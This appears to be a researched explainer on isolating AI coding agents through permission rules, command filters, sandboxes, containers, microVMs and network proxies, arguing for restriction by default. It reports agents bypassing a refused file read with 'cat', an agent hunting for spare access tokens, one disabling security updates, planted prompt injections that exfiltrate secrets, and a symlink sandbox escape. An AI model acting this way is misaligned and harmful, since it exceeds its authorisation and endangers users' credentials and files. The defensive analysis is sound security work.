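# Sandboxing autonomous coding agents: isolation, permissions and safe defaults

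## What coding agents can do on a computer and what can go wrong

A coding agent is a language model that writes, edits and runs code by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. Programmers install one on their own machine and give it tasks such as fixing a bug or upgrading a library. Well-known products include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that such products have millions of users and that an agent may run hundreds of file operations and shell commands on its user's machine.

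The model only produces text. A second program, the harness, reads that text, carries out the actions it requests and applies any permission rules. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are, strictly speaking, harnesses. A tool call is a request from the model for an action, such as editing a file or running a command.

### One small task, step by step

Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example session that starts with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". (Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.) The harness sends the model this request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call to run `npm test` in the shell, the text interface through which programmers start other programs. The harness runs the command and returns the output, which lists three failures. The model then calls tools to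 read auth.ts and the matching test file, and the harness returns the contents of both. After that, the model calls tools to edit auth.ts and run `npm test` again, and all three tests pass. The model then replies with text and no tool call, which ends the loop.

That is five tool calls, two of them to the shell. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's Codex. The harness runs the requested command, appends the output to everything the model has seen so far, and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times before control returns to the user.

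This loop runs without a person unless the harness stops for a permission prompt, a request to approve or refuse one action before it runs. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a few possible answers. One answer approves the command and tells Claude Code not to ask again for commands of this form. That answer puts the command on an allowlist, a list of commands, folders or network addresses that the agent may use without asking, and Claude Code keeps the entry for later sessions in the same project.

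The prompt doesn't show what `npm test` will do. The command runs whatever test script the project's configuration names, and that script can load third-party libraries and start other programs, all under the user's account. The operating system checks which account a process belongs to, but it cannot detect whether a person or a language model chose the command. So without further limits, a test script can read the private keys in the user's home folder, delete unrelated documents, or use a saved password to change a live database.

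Zhong and colleagues give the example of running `cargo build`, the standard build command for the Rust language, on a project with a malicious dependency. The user sees an ordinary build command, but the build script silently reads their SSH key (a file that grants access to other computers) and changes the shell's configuration.

### Why the shell matters

Harnesses come with built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files. Because the harness itself opens the file, it can check the path first and block the built-in reading tool from the folder of SSH keys. A program started from the shell is a separate process that requests files directly from the operating system, so its requests bypass the harness's path check.

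Agents do take this route, even when they are not under attack. Zhong and colleagues collected reports in which the harness refused a built-in read and the agent printed the same file with `cat`, a standard shell command. UT Austin's course slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, use `cat` as their example of what a read rule cannot stop, but this looks out of date for Claude Code. Anthropic now documents that its file rules also cover `cat` and several other commands that the harness recognises. It acknowledges that the rules do not cover a Python or Node script that opens files itself, such as the test suite in the example above.

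Removing the shell would close the gap, but the agent would lose most of its usefulness because it runs tests, compilers and package installers there. Some recent designs instead give the model little besides a shell.

### Three kinds of control

Zhong and colleagues sort existing protections into rules on built-in tools, filters on command text, and sandboxes. The rules on built-in tools, just described, control access to paths precisely but do not cover anything the shell starts.

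A harness can filter shell commands by comparing their text with a list of patterns, then allowing the command, refusing it or asking the user. Zhong and colleagues counted roughly 150 default rules in Claude Code and 120 in Codex, against 10 in OpenCode, another coding agent. But the text of a command is a poor guide to its effect. A filter that blocks the deletion command `rm` still allows `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python that removes the same file. A routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` can do anything that the file setup.py contains. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to restrict the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses, which fails to match the same request if an option comes before the address or the address is in a variable. The company tells users that a rule against a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". Such filters are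 still useful for catching accidents in their usual form.

A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, that limits which files, network addresses and processes the agent's commands can reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* distinguishes it from a filter partly by timing. The harness checks a command's text before it runs, while the operating system restricts the running process. The operating system's limits therefore hold even if the command does more than its name suggests, and they apply to every program the command starts. Our test script would run inside the boundary along with everything it loads.

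Sandboxing reduces the blast radius, meaning everything an action could damage if it went wrong, but it doesn't make a wrong action less likely. An agent with permission to edit a project can still wreck that project from inside the sandbox. The sandbox also may not cover all of the agent's tools. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, while the built-in file tools and any connected tool servers (separate programs that give the agent extra abilities) run outside it. Bolin describes a similar limit in Codex, where outside tool servers must enforce their own guardrails.

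Sandboxes also block some legitimate work, such as tests that need a forbidden network connection. Harnesses therefore allow escalation, a request to run one action outside the sandbox or with wider access. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a review from the security firm NCC Group, found an escalation path in all three products it examined: Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

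All of these controls act before or during an action. A checkpoint, which is a saved state of files or of a session, helps afterwards. Restoring it can bring back an overwritten file, but cannot retrieve a password that has already left the machine.

### What an agent is able to do, and when it must ask

The Texas slides reduce every permission system to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. People often confuse the two because a prompt feels like a barrier. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a separate Codex setting for each. The sandbox mode determines what commands can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop for permission. Users can combine the settings freely. For example, in read-only mode with prompts turned off, Codex cannot change files and never asks for permission.

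It is easy to end up with the opposite combination, many prompts and no sandbox. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most edits and shell commands, so a user may answer dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Each prompt gives the user a chance to refuse, but with the sandbox off, every command they approve still runs with all of their access rights.

Bypass mode, often called YOLO mode, turns off permission prompts, but whether it also turns off the sandbox depends on the tool, which can catch users out. In Codex, the `--yolo` option removes both the prompts and the sandbox. In Claude Code, bypass mode removes nearly all the prompts but leaves the sandbox on if the user has enabled it. This protection is limited because, according to Anthropic's documentation, a command that fails inside the sandbox may be retried outside it, and in bypass mode that retry normally runs without a prompt.

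An allowlist can have the same effect. If a user once told Claude Code to stop asking about `npm test`, the saved rule also approves retrying it outside the sandbox under the default settings, where the command can access more.

People who see many prompts also tend to approve them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. Plaskett calls this a major concern and says it has pushed vendors towards sandboxes and automated reviewers. An automated reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. Once the reviewer allows a command, only a sandbox or some other isolation limits what that command can access.

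### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something harmful. Anthropic sells Claude Code and wrote the piece to introduce its automated reviewer, but the list is useful regardless of one's opinion of that product.

The first risk is overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens it could use. Anthropic says such actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

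In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It may, for example, confuse a shared resource with a test copy. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the shell reads an unescaped tilde as shorthand for that folder.

In prompt injection, text in a file, web page or tool output makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. A project file might contain an instruction to post the project's stored passwords to a web address "for validation". The agent might comply because it receives the file's contents and its user's request as parts of one long text. Zhong and colleagues found attacks of this type planted in project files, in web pages and in issues on GitHub, the code-hosting site.

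The remaining cause Anthropic lists is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. The company wrote that it was not then seeing this in practice. It was describing its own models, at a time when Claude Code still asked a person for approval by default, so the statement may not apply to other vendors' models or to later systems.

Anthropic's list places every cause in the agent, but Zhong and colleagues also trace harm to harnesses whose guardrails fail and to users who approve everything. They describe one failure that fits none of Anthropic's headings very well. In a long session, the harness condenses the earlier conversation to save space, and the user's instruction (for example, "always quote file paths") drops out of what the model can see. A more capable model would not fix this, because it could not see the instruction either.

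A sandbox works much the same way whatever causes a harmful command. If it keeps commands out of the home folder, it protects those files from both a stray tilde and a planted instruction. Reviewing actions is harder because the reviewer has to judge what the user meant to authorise, and an overeager action may go only slightly beyond that.

### Three views of the right default

Zhong and colleagues compared the sandboxes of six harnesses. In Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot, the sandbox was off until the user turned it on. In Codex and Cursor, it was on by default, but they offered to rerun failed commands outside it. OpenCode had no sandbox.

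A single product can have some safeguards on by default and others off. Claude Code originally asked a person to approve every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026, the company announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated reviewer would take over these approvals for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. Current versions start terminal sessions that way on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. The sandbox remains off until the user enables it. Claude Code therefore has opt-out review and opt-in isolation, so whether it is "safe by default" depends on which of the two is meant.

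There are three main views on how a coding agent's access should be controlled by default. The first is that the agent should start in a sandbox with narrow access and gain more only when the user explicitly chooses the extra risk. OpenAI ships Codex in roughly this way. The second is that the agent should start with the user's own access rights and leave isolation to the user. Earendil Works, for example, ships its coding agent Pi without a built-in permission system and advises users who need stronger boundaries to run it in a container or sandbox. The third is that an automated reviewer should decide whether each action may run, as one now does in Claude Code.

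## How a sandbox limits the damage

The three views disagree partly about how much protection a sandbox gives, which depends on the kind of sandbox and the limits its user has set.

Most sandboxes rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to send the kernel a request called a system call, and the kernel either carries it out or returns an error. Inside a sandbox, the kernel refuses some requests that it would normally grant to the same user. A virtual machine goes further by giving the agent a separate kernel, which controls only what is inside the virtual machine.

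### Kinds of isolation, from weakest to strongest

The simplest option is to run the agent's commands under a separate user account. The kernel's ordinary permission checks then stop those commands from changing the user's files. The two accounts still share the kernel, the installed programs, the network connection and any files that everyone on the machine can access. Someone, usually with administrator rights, also has to create the account and give it access to the project.

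In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes how OpenAI runs the agent's commands under separate accounts as one part of a larger sandbox. The accounts mainly let firewall rules apply to the agent's commands but not to the user's own programs. Windows normally stops one user from reading another's profile folder, which would keep private files from the agent. But OpenAI wanted Codex's commands to read whatever the user can read, so its setup program gives the new accounts access to that folder.

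An operating-system sandbox usually runs commands under the user's own account, with extra restrictions enforced by the kernel. The commands still share that kernel with everything else on the machine. On macOS, harnesses use a built-in framework called Seatbelt. The harness supplies a profile of what the command may do, and macOS applies it when the command starts.

On Linux, harnesses build the sandbox from several parts. Bubblewrap is a program that starts a command in its own namespaces, which give it a separate view of the disk, the network and other running processes. A harness can make the whole disk visible but read-only, then add the project folder as writable. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, builds its Linux sandbox this way. Landlock, a kernel feature, restricts a process to listed folders and network ports. Seccomp, another kernel feature, filters system calls by type.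 Codex combines Bubblewrap with seccomp, according to OpenAI. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock with seccomp instead. In this design, the kernel enforces all the fixed rules, and a supervising process outside the sandbox handles only decisions that depend on what the command is doing, such as whether it may connect to a particular host.

Windows has no ready-made sandbox that suits a coding agent, so Wiesen's team had to build one. They considered AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, but it is designed for apps whose access needs are known in advance, and a coding agent may run any build tool on the machine. They also considered marking the project folder as low-trust, but that would have let every low-trust process on the computer write to it.

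On Windows, Codex runs commands with a write-restricted token, a process credential that makes Windows check each write twice. The account must have permission to write to the file, and so must at least one identity on a short list attached to the token. Codex creates an artificial identity for this list and gives it write access to the project folder. The command then can't write almost anywhere else, even if its account has wide access.

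These sandboxes start quickly. Wang and Zheng list startup times of about 30 milliseconds for Bubblewrap and similar tools, 6 for Sandlock and 300 for a Docker container running without administrator rights. Wang works for the company behind Sandlock, and in their experiments they timed only Sandlock and an ordinary Docker container, so the other figures are probably rough. The gap matters if the harness starts a new sandbox for each command, since an agent may run dozens of commands a minute, but it matters much less if one container stays open for the whole session.

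A container has its own set of programs and files. The host's kernel isolates it from the rest of the machine using namespaces and limits on resources such as memory. The main practical difference from an operating-system sandbox is that a container starts with none of the user's files, whereas a sandboxed command can usually see the user's whole disk at the start. If the user adds only the project folder, the container won't have their SSH keys. The harness can also run inside the container, so the boundary covers its file tools as well as its shell commands.

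The container still shares the host's kernel. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a guide for its own software teams, notes that kernel flaws have let programs escape from containers. Some products add a layer between the container and the kernel. gVisor, for example, handles a container's system calls in a separate program, though Wang and Zheng say this slows down build tools and breaks some of them.

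A virtual machine runs a complete second operating system. A hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, enforces the boundary with help from the processor. Code that defeats the virtual machine's own kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, which is why the Cambridge guide rates this boundary as materially stronger than a container's. The host and the virtual machine still share the hardware, the hypervisor, and any folders and network access the user provides. Docker now sells a product called Docker Sandboxes that gives each agent a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. The Cambridge teams are trialling it and describe their advice as provisional.

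The main drawback of a virtual machine is the effort of setting it up. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates that effort as high, compared with medium for a ready-made development container and minimal for Claude Code's built-in sandbox on a Mac. Startup time is less of a problem, as Wang and Zheng list about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, a microVM system. A virtual machine can also separate the agent from the files and tools it needs. Wiesen's team rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, because Codex needed the user's actual copy of the project and installed tools. Windows Sandbox is also unavailable on the Home edition of Windows.

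Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM when a machine runs hostile code from several users, even though they have a lighter product to promote. A developer running an agent on their own laptop faces a milder threat, and an operating-system sandbox may well be enough.

Finally, the agent can run on the provider's computers. Anthropic's cloud sessions each get a virtual machine, and OpenAI's cloud version of Codex uses containers. Either way, the agent's commands cannot touch the user's laptop. The user has to trust the provider with the code and any credentials the task needs, but this adds less exposure than it might seem. Anthropic points out that the files the agent reads go to the model's provider even when the agent runs locally in a sandbox.

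### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the post that introduced Claude Code's sandbox, argues that limits on files and limits on the network each fail without the other. If a command can write only to the project but can reach any website, a hijacked agent can still read the user's SSH key and send it away, because copying a key doesn't change any file.

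Suppose the command has no network access but can write anywhere. It can add a line to the shell's start-up file, and the next time the user opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

In the usual configuration, the network limit provides more of the protection. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer by default. According to Anthropic, this includes the SSH folder and the file that holds Amazon cloud credentials. Codex's default is similar. Under these defaults, a command can read SSH keys, and only the network limit stops it from sending them anywhere. The 2025 post's claim that a compromised Claude Code cannot steal SSH keys therefore depends on that limit. Users who want a second layer can also block reads. In Claude Code, they can block access to the whole home folder except the project, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes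 how to make chosen files unreadable in Codex.

Some files inside the project folder also need protection from writes, because they contain instructions that the harness or another program will later carry out. These include Claude Code's settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs at certain moments, such as before saving a commit. A command that edited the settings could give commands in the next session more access. Anthropic therefore prevents sandboxed commands from changing a list of protected files, even if the user has made the surrounding folder writable. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, and Zed does not even let its agent request write access to it.

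#### How a proxy with an allowlist works

An agent without network access cannot download a library, so harnesses often let commands connect through a proxy, a program that checks network requests before passing them on.

Claude Code blocks direct network connections from sandboxed commands and routes their traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. When `npm`, a JavaScript package manager, requests a file from registry.npmjs.org, the proxy checks that domain against an allowlist, which is empty at first. If the domain is listed, the proxy makes the connection. Otherwise, the command waits for the user or an automated reviewer to decide, or fails if someone has locked the list.

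The harness passes the proxy's address to programs through environment variables, which are named values that every program can read when it starts. Programs that ignore these variables, including most database drivers, cannot connect even to a permitted host, because the proxy is the only way out of the sandbox.

OpenAI's first Windows prototype shows why a sandbox has to remove the direct route. It set the same kind of variables, pointing them at a dead address so that requests would fail. Git and the common package installers failed as intended, but a program that opened its own connection could still get through. Wiesen calls this protection only "advisory". Windows Firewall could have blocked the traffic properly, but its rules cannot identify a process by its restricted token. A rule for `python.exe` would also have blocked the user's own Python programs, and a rule for the user's account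 would have blocked everything running under it.

Codex therefore now creates two separate accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Creating the accounts requires administrator rights, which the team had hoped to avoid. OpenAI still offers a version without separate accounts as a fallback.

An allowlist controls where data can go but has much less control over what that data contains. Claude Code's proxy can normally read the name of the host but not the encrypted contents of the request. If the list includes github.com, a command can download a library from GitHub, but it might also upload private code to a stranger's account. Anthropic warns about this case and adds that code can sometimes disguise its real destination from the proxy. Broad entries are common because so much software depends on those domains. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives a preset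 list of about 70 domains for downloading dependencies, including github.com, google.com and azure.com.

More precise rules are possible. OpenAI lets Codex cloud users block all web requests except those meant for fetching information, which removes the usual ways of uploading data. Sandlock can allow or refuse individual paths on a website. It can optionally do this for encrypted traffic too, but it has to decrypt the traffic first, so programs inside the sandbox must accept an extra security certificate.

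Permission settings can also undo a network limit. In Claude Code's bypass mode, sandboxed commands can reach a host outside the allowlist unless someone has locked the list or denied that host by name. These commands can also read the SSH folder by default. A user who turns on both the sandbox and bypass mode, expecting the sandbox to make up for the missing prompts, may therefore have no protection against someone stealing their SSH keys.

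### Codex cloud's two phases

Codex cloud avoids some of these difficulties by giving a task network access and secrets for only part of its run. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex first creates a container and copies the project into it, then runs a setup script that installs the libraries the project needs. During setup, the container has internet access and any secrets the user has stored for the task, such as a password for a private package registry.

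Before the agent starts, Codex removes the secrets and turns off the internet connection. The agent then edits files and runs tests using the libraries already installed. When it finishes, the user sees its answer and a list of changes to the files. Users can turn on internet access while the agent runs, with or without an allowlist.

In an example from OpenAI, a user asks Codex to fix a bug described in a planted report, which tells the agent to run a command that sends the project's latest commit to an outside server. If the agent has internet access, the code leaks. The default settings block that access, so the request would fail even if the agent ran the command.

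This design separates things that are dangerous together. Wang and Zheng cite the "lethal trifecta" described by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that reads a stranger's bug report while it has a password and internet access has all three. In Codex cloud's agent phase, the agent normally has no stored secrets or internet access, though it can still read the project's private code.

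The protection covers only passwords that the user has labelled as secrets, which Codex cloud removes before the agent phase. Ordinary environment variables stay available throughout the task, so the agent can still read a password saved as one. That password would be at risk if the user later allowed internet access.

### A package with a hidden script

Suppose a user asks an agent on their laptop to add a small library, and the agent installs it with a package manager. Many package managers let a package supply a script that runs during installation. An attacker has hidden code in this package's script that reads the user's SSH key, adds a line to the shell's start-up file, deletes files in the project, and sends whatever it has collected to the attacker's server.

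As in the earlier `cargo build` example, the user would see only an ordinary command.

The table shows what happens under four configurations. The write limits confine changes to the project folder. The read limits also hide the home folder, apart from the project. In the last column, the package manager has already downloaded the package, because it could not otherwise install it without a network.

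| Action by the script | No sandbox | Write limits only | Write and read limits | Write and read limits, no network |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reads the SSH key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Edits the shell start-up file | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deletes project files | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Sends data out | Succeeds, key included | Succeeds, key included | Succeeds, without the key | Blocked |

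Write limits alone stop only one of the four actions. They keep the script from surviving in the start-up file, but the attacker still gets the key and may not need to come back. Read limits protect the key, but the script can still send out the project's source code, as well as any password it finds in an environment variable, because hiding a file doesn't hide these values.

The default limits in Codex and in Claude Code's sandbox don't fit any of these columns, since they restrict writing and network access but leave reading mostly open. The script can read the key but has no general way to send it as long as the network limit holds. However, a user is likely to open the network during an installation. Approving only the package registry leaves the script one place to send data, while approving all internet access lets it send the key anywhere.

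One way to prevent this is to stop installation scripts from running. The instructions for running Pi in a container do this with an `npm` option. That blocks the attack in this example, but some packages need their scripts to work. The malicious package's main code could also do the same damage later, when the project's tests load it.

All four configurations allow the deletion, because a coding agent needs to be able to change the project's files. The user can restore files that were committed to Git, unless the script also deleted the commits. Codex guards against that during sandboxed commands by making the `.git` folder read-only. Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration inside the folder, so the commit history remains writable. Commits stored on another server would survive in either case, but uncommitted work would be lost.

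Sandlock can deal with deletion more directly by holding back every change a command makes to the files, so that the user can inspect the changes and keep or discard them. The script would appear to delete the project, but the original files would still be there. Sandlock cannot do the same for network traffic.

In Codex cloud, this script would do different damage. If the setup phase installs the package, the script finds no SSH key from the user's laptop, the start-up file it edits belongs to a temporary container, and the project files it deletes are a copy. But the setup phase has internet access and the task's secrets, so the script can send out both the source code and the secrets. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, which is too late to prevent this. Separating the two phases therefore hardly protects against a malicious library that the setup script installs, though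 it protects well against a hijacked agent.

The contents of a temporary container may also persist between tasks. OpenAI saves a copy of the container after setup and keeps it for up to 12 hours so that later tasks start faster. On business plans, everyone with access to the environment shares this copy, so anything the script changed during setup would presumably carry over to the next person's task.

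### What a sandbox leaves exposed

The project folder is the largest gap. The agent has to read it, so the agent and the programs it runs can see any secret stored there, such as the passwords developers often keep in a file named `.env`. *Deliberately exposed and out of scope*, a page about one developer's sandbox for Claude, recommends keeping production credentials out of the project folder. The agent can also damage the project's code, and a virtual machine doesn't prevent this if the agent works on the user's live copy.

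#### Credentials and services

A sandbox cannot protect a service that the user has given the agent permission to change. If the agent has a working password for a live database and a permitted connection to it, the sandbox treats a command to delete the database like any other traffic.

Users can also hand over credentials without noticing. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code inherit the environment variables of the program that started them, which often include access tokens for cloud services. Stronger isolation doesn't necessarily solve this. An example extension for Pi runs the agent's commands in a microVM, but they still receive the host's environment variables.

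Several products can keep real credentials out of the sandbox. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder and have the proxy replace it with the real token when the command contacts an approved host. The proxy has to decrypt the request to do this. Docker Sandboxes does something similar. Anthropic's cloud sessions use a separate proxy for GitHub, which checks that the agent is sending code to the right branch before adding the user's token.

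This prevents a script from stealing the token and using it elsewhere, but it doesn't prevent misuse during the session, because requests to the approved host still carry the user's authority. The branch check is better at preventing such misuse because it is based on what the agent is trying to do with the token. For other services, the closest equivalent is a token with narrow rights, such as one that can read a database but not change it.

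Local services can be just as dangerous. Docker, for example, accepts instructions through a file called a socket, and Anthropic warns that access to this file effectively gives a sandboxed command access to the whole host. The Docker Sandboxes product avoids the problem by running a separate copy of Docker inside each virtual machine, so an agent can build and run containers without any connection to the user's own.

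#### Tools that run outside the boundary

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so its limits apply less widely than a user might expect. For example, the list of permitted websites does not restrict the built-in tool for fetching web pages, and hiding a file from shell commands does not hide it from the built-in reading tool. Scripts the user has set to run automatically at certain points have the user's full access.

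Anthropic does not consider this sandbox sufficient by itself for fully unattended work. It recommends putting the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, which applies the same operating-system limits to an entire program. Extensions can run outside the sandbox in other products too. In Pi's microVM example, the built-in tools run inside the virtual machine, but tools added by other extensions run on the host unless their developers arrange otherwise.

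If a program the sandbox needs is missing, or the sandbox doesn't support the operating system, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Users can configure Claude Code not to start in those cases. Anthropic suggests that users test the boundary by having Claude try to create a file in the home folder, which should fail.

Sandboxes also have bugs, and a single bug can let hostile code escape. Vendors fix the flaws they learn about, so an up-to-date sandbox is safer than an old one, but no sandbox is certain to contain hostile code.

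#### Files the user runs later

The sandbox restricts commands while the agent runs them, but it doesn't restrict the files they leave behind if the user later runs those files outside it. Zed describes an agent that adds a build script to a Rust project. The script can do little harm inside the sandbox, but if the user then builds the project in an ordinary terminal, the script runs with all of the user's access rights.

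Code that an agent writes may run outside the sandbox without the user starting it. Code editors often run helper programs that analyse a project as soon as its files change, and for some languages this involves running code from the project. The sandbox for Zed's agent does not cover these helpers, even though they run in the same editor.

Protecting start-up files and Git hooks reduces this risk, because a harness can list those dangerous locations in advance. It can't protect source code and build scripts in the same way, because the agent's job is to change them. Users can review the changes before running them, or build and test the project inside the same container or virtual machine as the agent. Reviewing takes time, and people miss things, especially in a long list of changes. Running everything inside the boundary is more reliable, but that protection ends when the code goes into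 production, where it has to run with real access.

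## The case for restriction by default and risk by explicit choice

A sandbox protects only the people who run one, so supporters of restriction by default want the harness to switch it on for everyone. They want the sandbox to allow only what ordinary coding needs: reading and editing the project and running its tests. The agent would need the user's agreement to install a package, push code to a server or change files elsewhere on the disk.

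The argument has four premises, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

### The premises

Models make mistakes that nobody can list in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical. It also gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots, a step few people would think to forbid beforehand.

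Even rare errors add up when an agent runs many commands. Suppose that one shell command in 10,000 does serious damage and that a developer's agent runs 200 commands a day. The developer should expect serious damage about once every 50 working days. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a long run of good behaviour is weak evidence that an agent needs no limits.

The premise that most users never change their settings has much less support, at least for coding agents. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's active terminal users had written a rule by June 2026 to allow some shell commands without a prompt. The default they were changing interrupted them constantly, so their behavior may not predict how people treat a sandbox that rarely interrupts them. The argument also works with the weaker premise that some users will leave the settings alone, and that these probably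 include many of the people who know least about the risks.

Some harm is irreversible. If someone downloads customer records with a stolen access token, cancelling the token doesn't undo the leak. A wrongly blocked command usually causes only a short delay. If p is the share of blocked actions that would have caused harm, H the size of that harm and c the loss from each interruption, blocking is worthwhile when p × H is greater than c. If each interruption takes one minute and the harm would waste a 40-hour week, p only has to exceed 1 in 2,400. By the same calculation, a sandbox that blocks thousands of harmless actions for each harmful one can cause more loss than it prevents.

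Finally, the vendor can build the protection once for everyone. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of eleven harnesses and found operating-system sandboxing to be one of the most expensive features to build, at several thousand lines of code. It is also easy to get wrong. Zed describes an attack that uses a symlink, a file-system entry that redirects to another location:

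1. The agent can already write to a project folder, and it asks for write access to a subfolder. The user sees a harmless path and approves.
2. Before the command starts, a second process controlled by the agent replaces the subfolder with a symlink to the user's home folder.
3. A careless sandbox follows the symlink and makes the home folder writable. The attacker can then add their own key to the list of keys that may log in to the machine.

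An attacker usually has only a few hundred microseconds between approval and launch to make the swap, but can keep trying. Zed's sandbox detects the swap and refuses to run the command. A developer who built a sandbox from the same parts over a weekend would quite likely miss the problem. However, a flaw in a vendor's sandbox exposes all of its users at once.

### Fail-safe defaults and official guidance

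Computer scientists made versions of this argument long before coding agents existed. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. Under this principle, a program has no access unless a rule grants it.

Their reason was that mistakes in the rules are easier to notice when access is denied by default. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, work stops and somebody soon complains. If the administrator instead forgets to forbid something, everything keeps working and the gap may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Likewise, a coding agent that lacks write access to a folder it needs will hit an error within minutes, but a user who forgets to block a file of cloud passwords may find out only after somebody has used them.

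The best-known sandboxes only partly meet this standard. Codex and Cursor grant write access folder by folder but leave reading mostly open, so the user has to list whatever should be off limits, which is the arrangement Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. In October 2026 Cursor added a stricter mode that requires the agent to ask before reading a file outside the project, but the user has to select it.

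Least privilege, another of the 1975 principles, means that a program should run with only the access its job requires. This is hard to apply to a coding agent because nobody knows at the start which tools a task will need, so harnesses start with narrow access and widen it on request. Psychological acceptability, also one of the 1975 principles, means that protection should be easy enough for people to use correctly and routinely. A default that forbade every write would satisfy least privilege for some tasks, but most programmers would soon turn it off.

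Government guidance applies similar ideas to commercial software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Overview* is part of a guide that US agencies and their international partners updated in October 2023. It defines products as secure by default if they resist common attacks at no extra charge and without further steps by the user. It adds that users who leave the safe settings should be made "acutely aware" that they are raising their risk, and compares this warning to the chime a car sounds when someone drives without a seat belt.

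The guide is particularly critical of hardening guides, the documents that tell customers how to make a product safe after they buy it. They can be hard to find, and many assume expert knowledge. Millions of customers then have to repeat work that a few manufacturers could do for all of them. According to the guide, when a customer suffers a breach because a protection was off, the manufacturer should consider turning it on by default instead of pointing to the manual.

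That guide says its principles apply to AI software, but its main examples are things like default passwords and login security. The 2026 guidance deals with agents directly. It tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to widen access in stages as they learn how the agent behaves. By default, an agent in an uncertain situation should stop and refer the matter to a person.

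The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote their guidance mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, so its caution may be excessive for a hobbyist's laptop. They also recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, so their advice supports restriction without ruling out automated review.

### How Codex applies the principle

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's aim as an agent that is productive inside a bounded environment. Everyday low-risk actions should cause no friction, while riskier ones should stop for review. Codex does this through its sandbox mode and approval policy.

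Codex's sandbox mode has three main settings. In `read-only`, Codex can look at files but not change them. In `workspace-write`, it can also edit the project and temporary folders and run commands there, without network access. `danger-full-access` removes the limits. The approval policy determines whether Codex asks before going beyond the sandbox. With `on-request` it asks, and with `never` it doesn't. The default is `workspace-write` with `on-request`.

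Suppose the agent edits a file and runs the project's tests. Both actions stay within the limits, so Codex doesn't ask about either. The agent then tries to install a package, which requires the network. Codex stops and asks the user, who can refuse, approve this one action or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Under `never`, the agent would get no network access and would have to work without the package.

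Codex also bases the starting permissions it recommends on how easily the user could undo a mistake. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it recommends `workspace-write` only for folders under version control, where earlier copies of the files exist, and `read-only` for other folders. This applies the irreversibility premise sensibly.

Codex used to have a more cautious approval policy, `untrusted`, which asked before running any command outside a trusted set. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that version 0.149.0 removed it. Cursor withdrew its "Ask Every Time" mode for new users in May 2026, though an empty allowlist has the same effect. Both companies seem to be relying less on frequent approval prompts and more on other controls, including sandboxes.

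Leaving Codex's sandbox requires an explicit choice, but some ways of making it feel less deliberate than others. In the terminal, the option's full name is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, which is hard to type by accident, but `--yolo` does the same thing. In the desktop app, full access is an item in a menu below the message box. Users may not expect full access to change web search as well. Codex normally searches a stored index of web pages, but with full access it searches the live web by default, which makes the agent more exposed to planted instructions just as it loses its sandbox.

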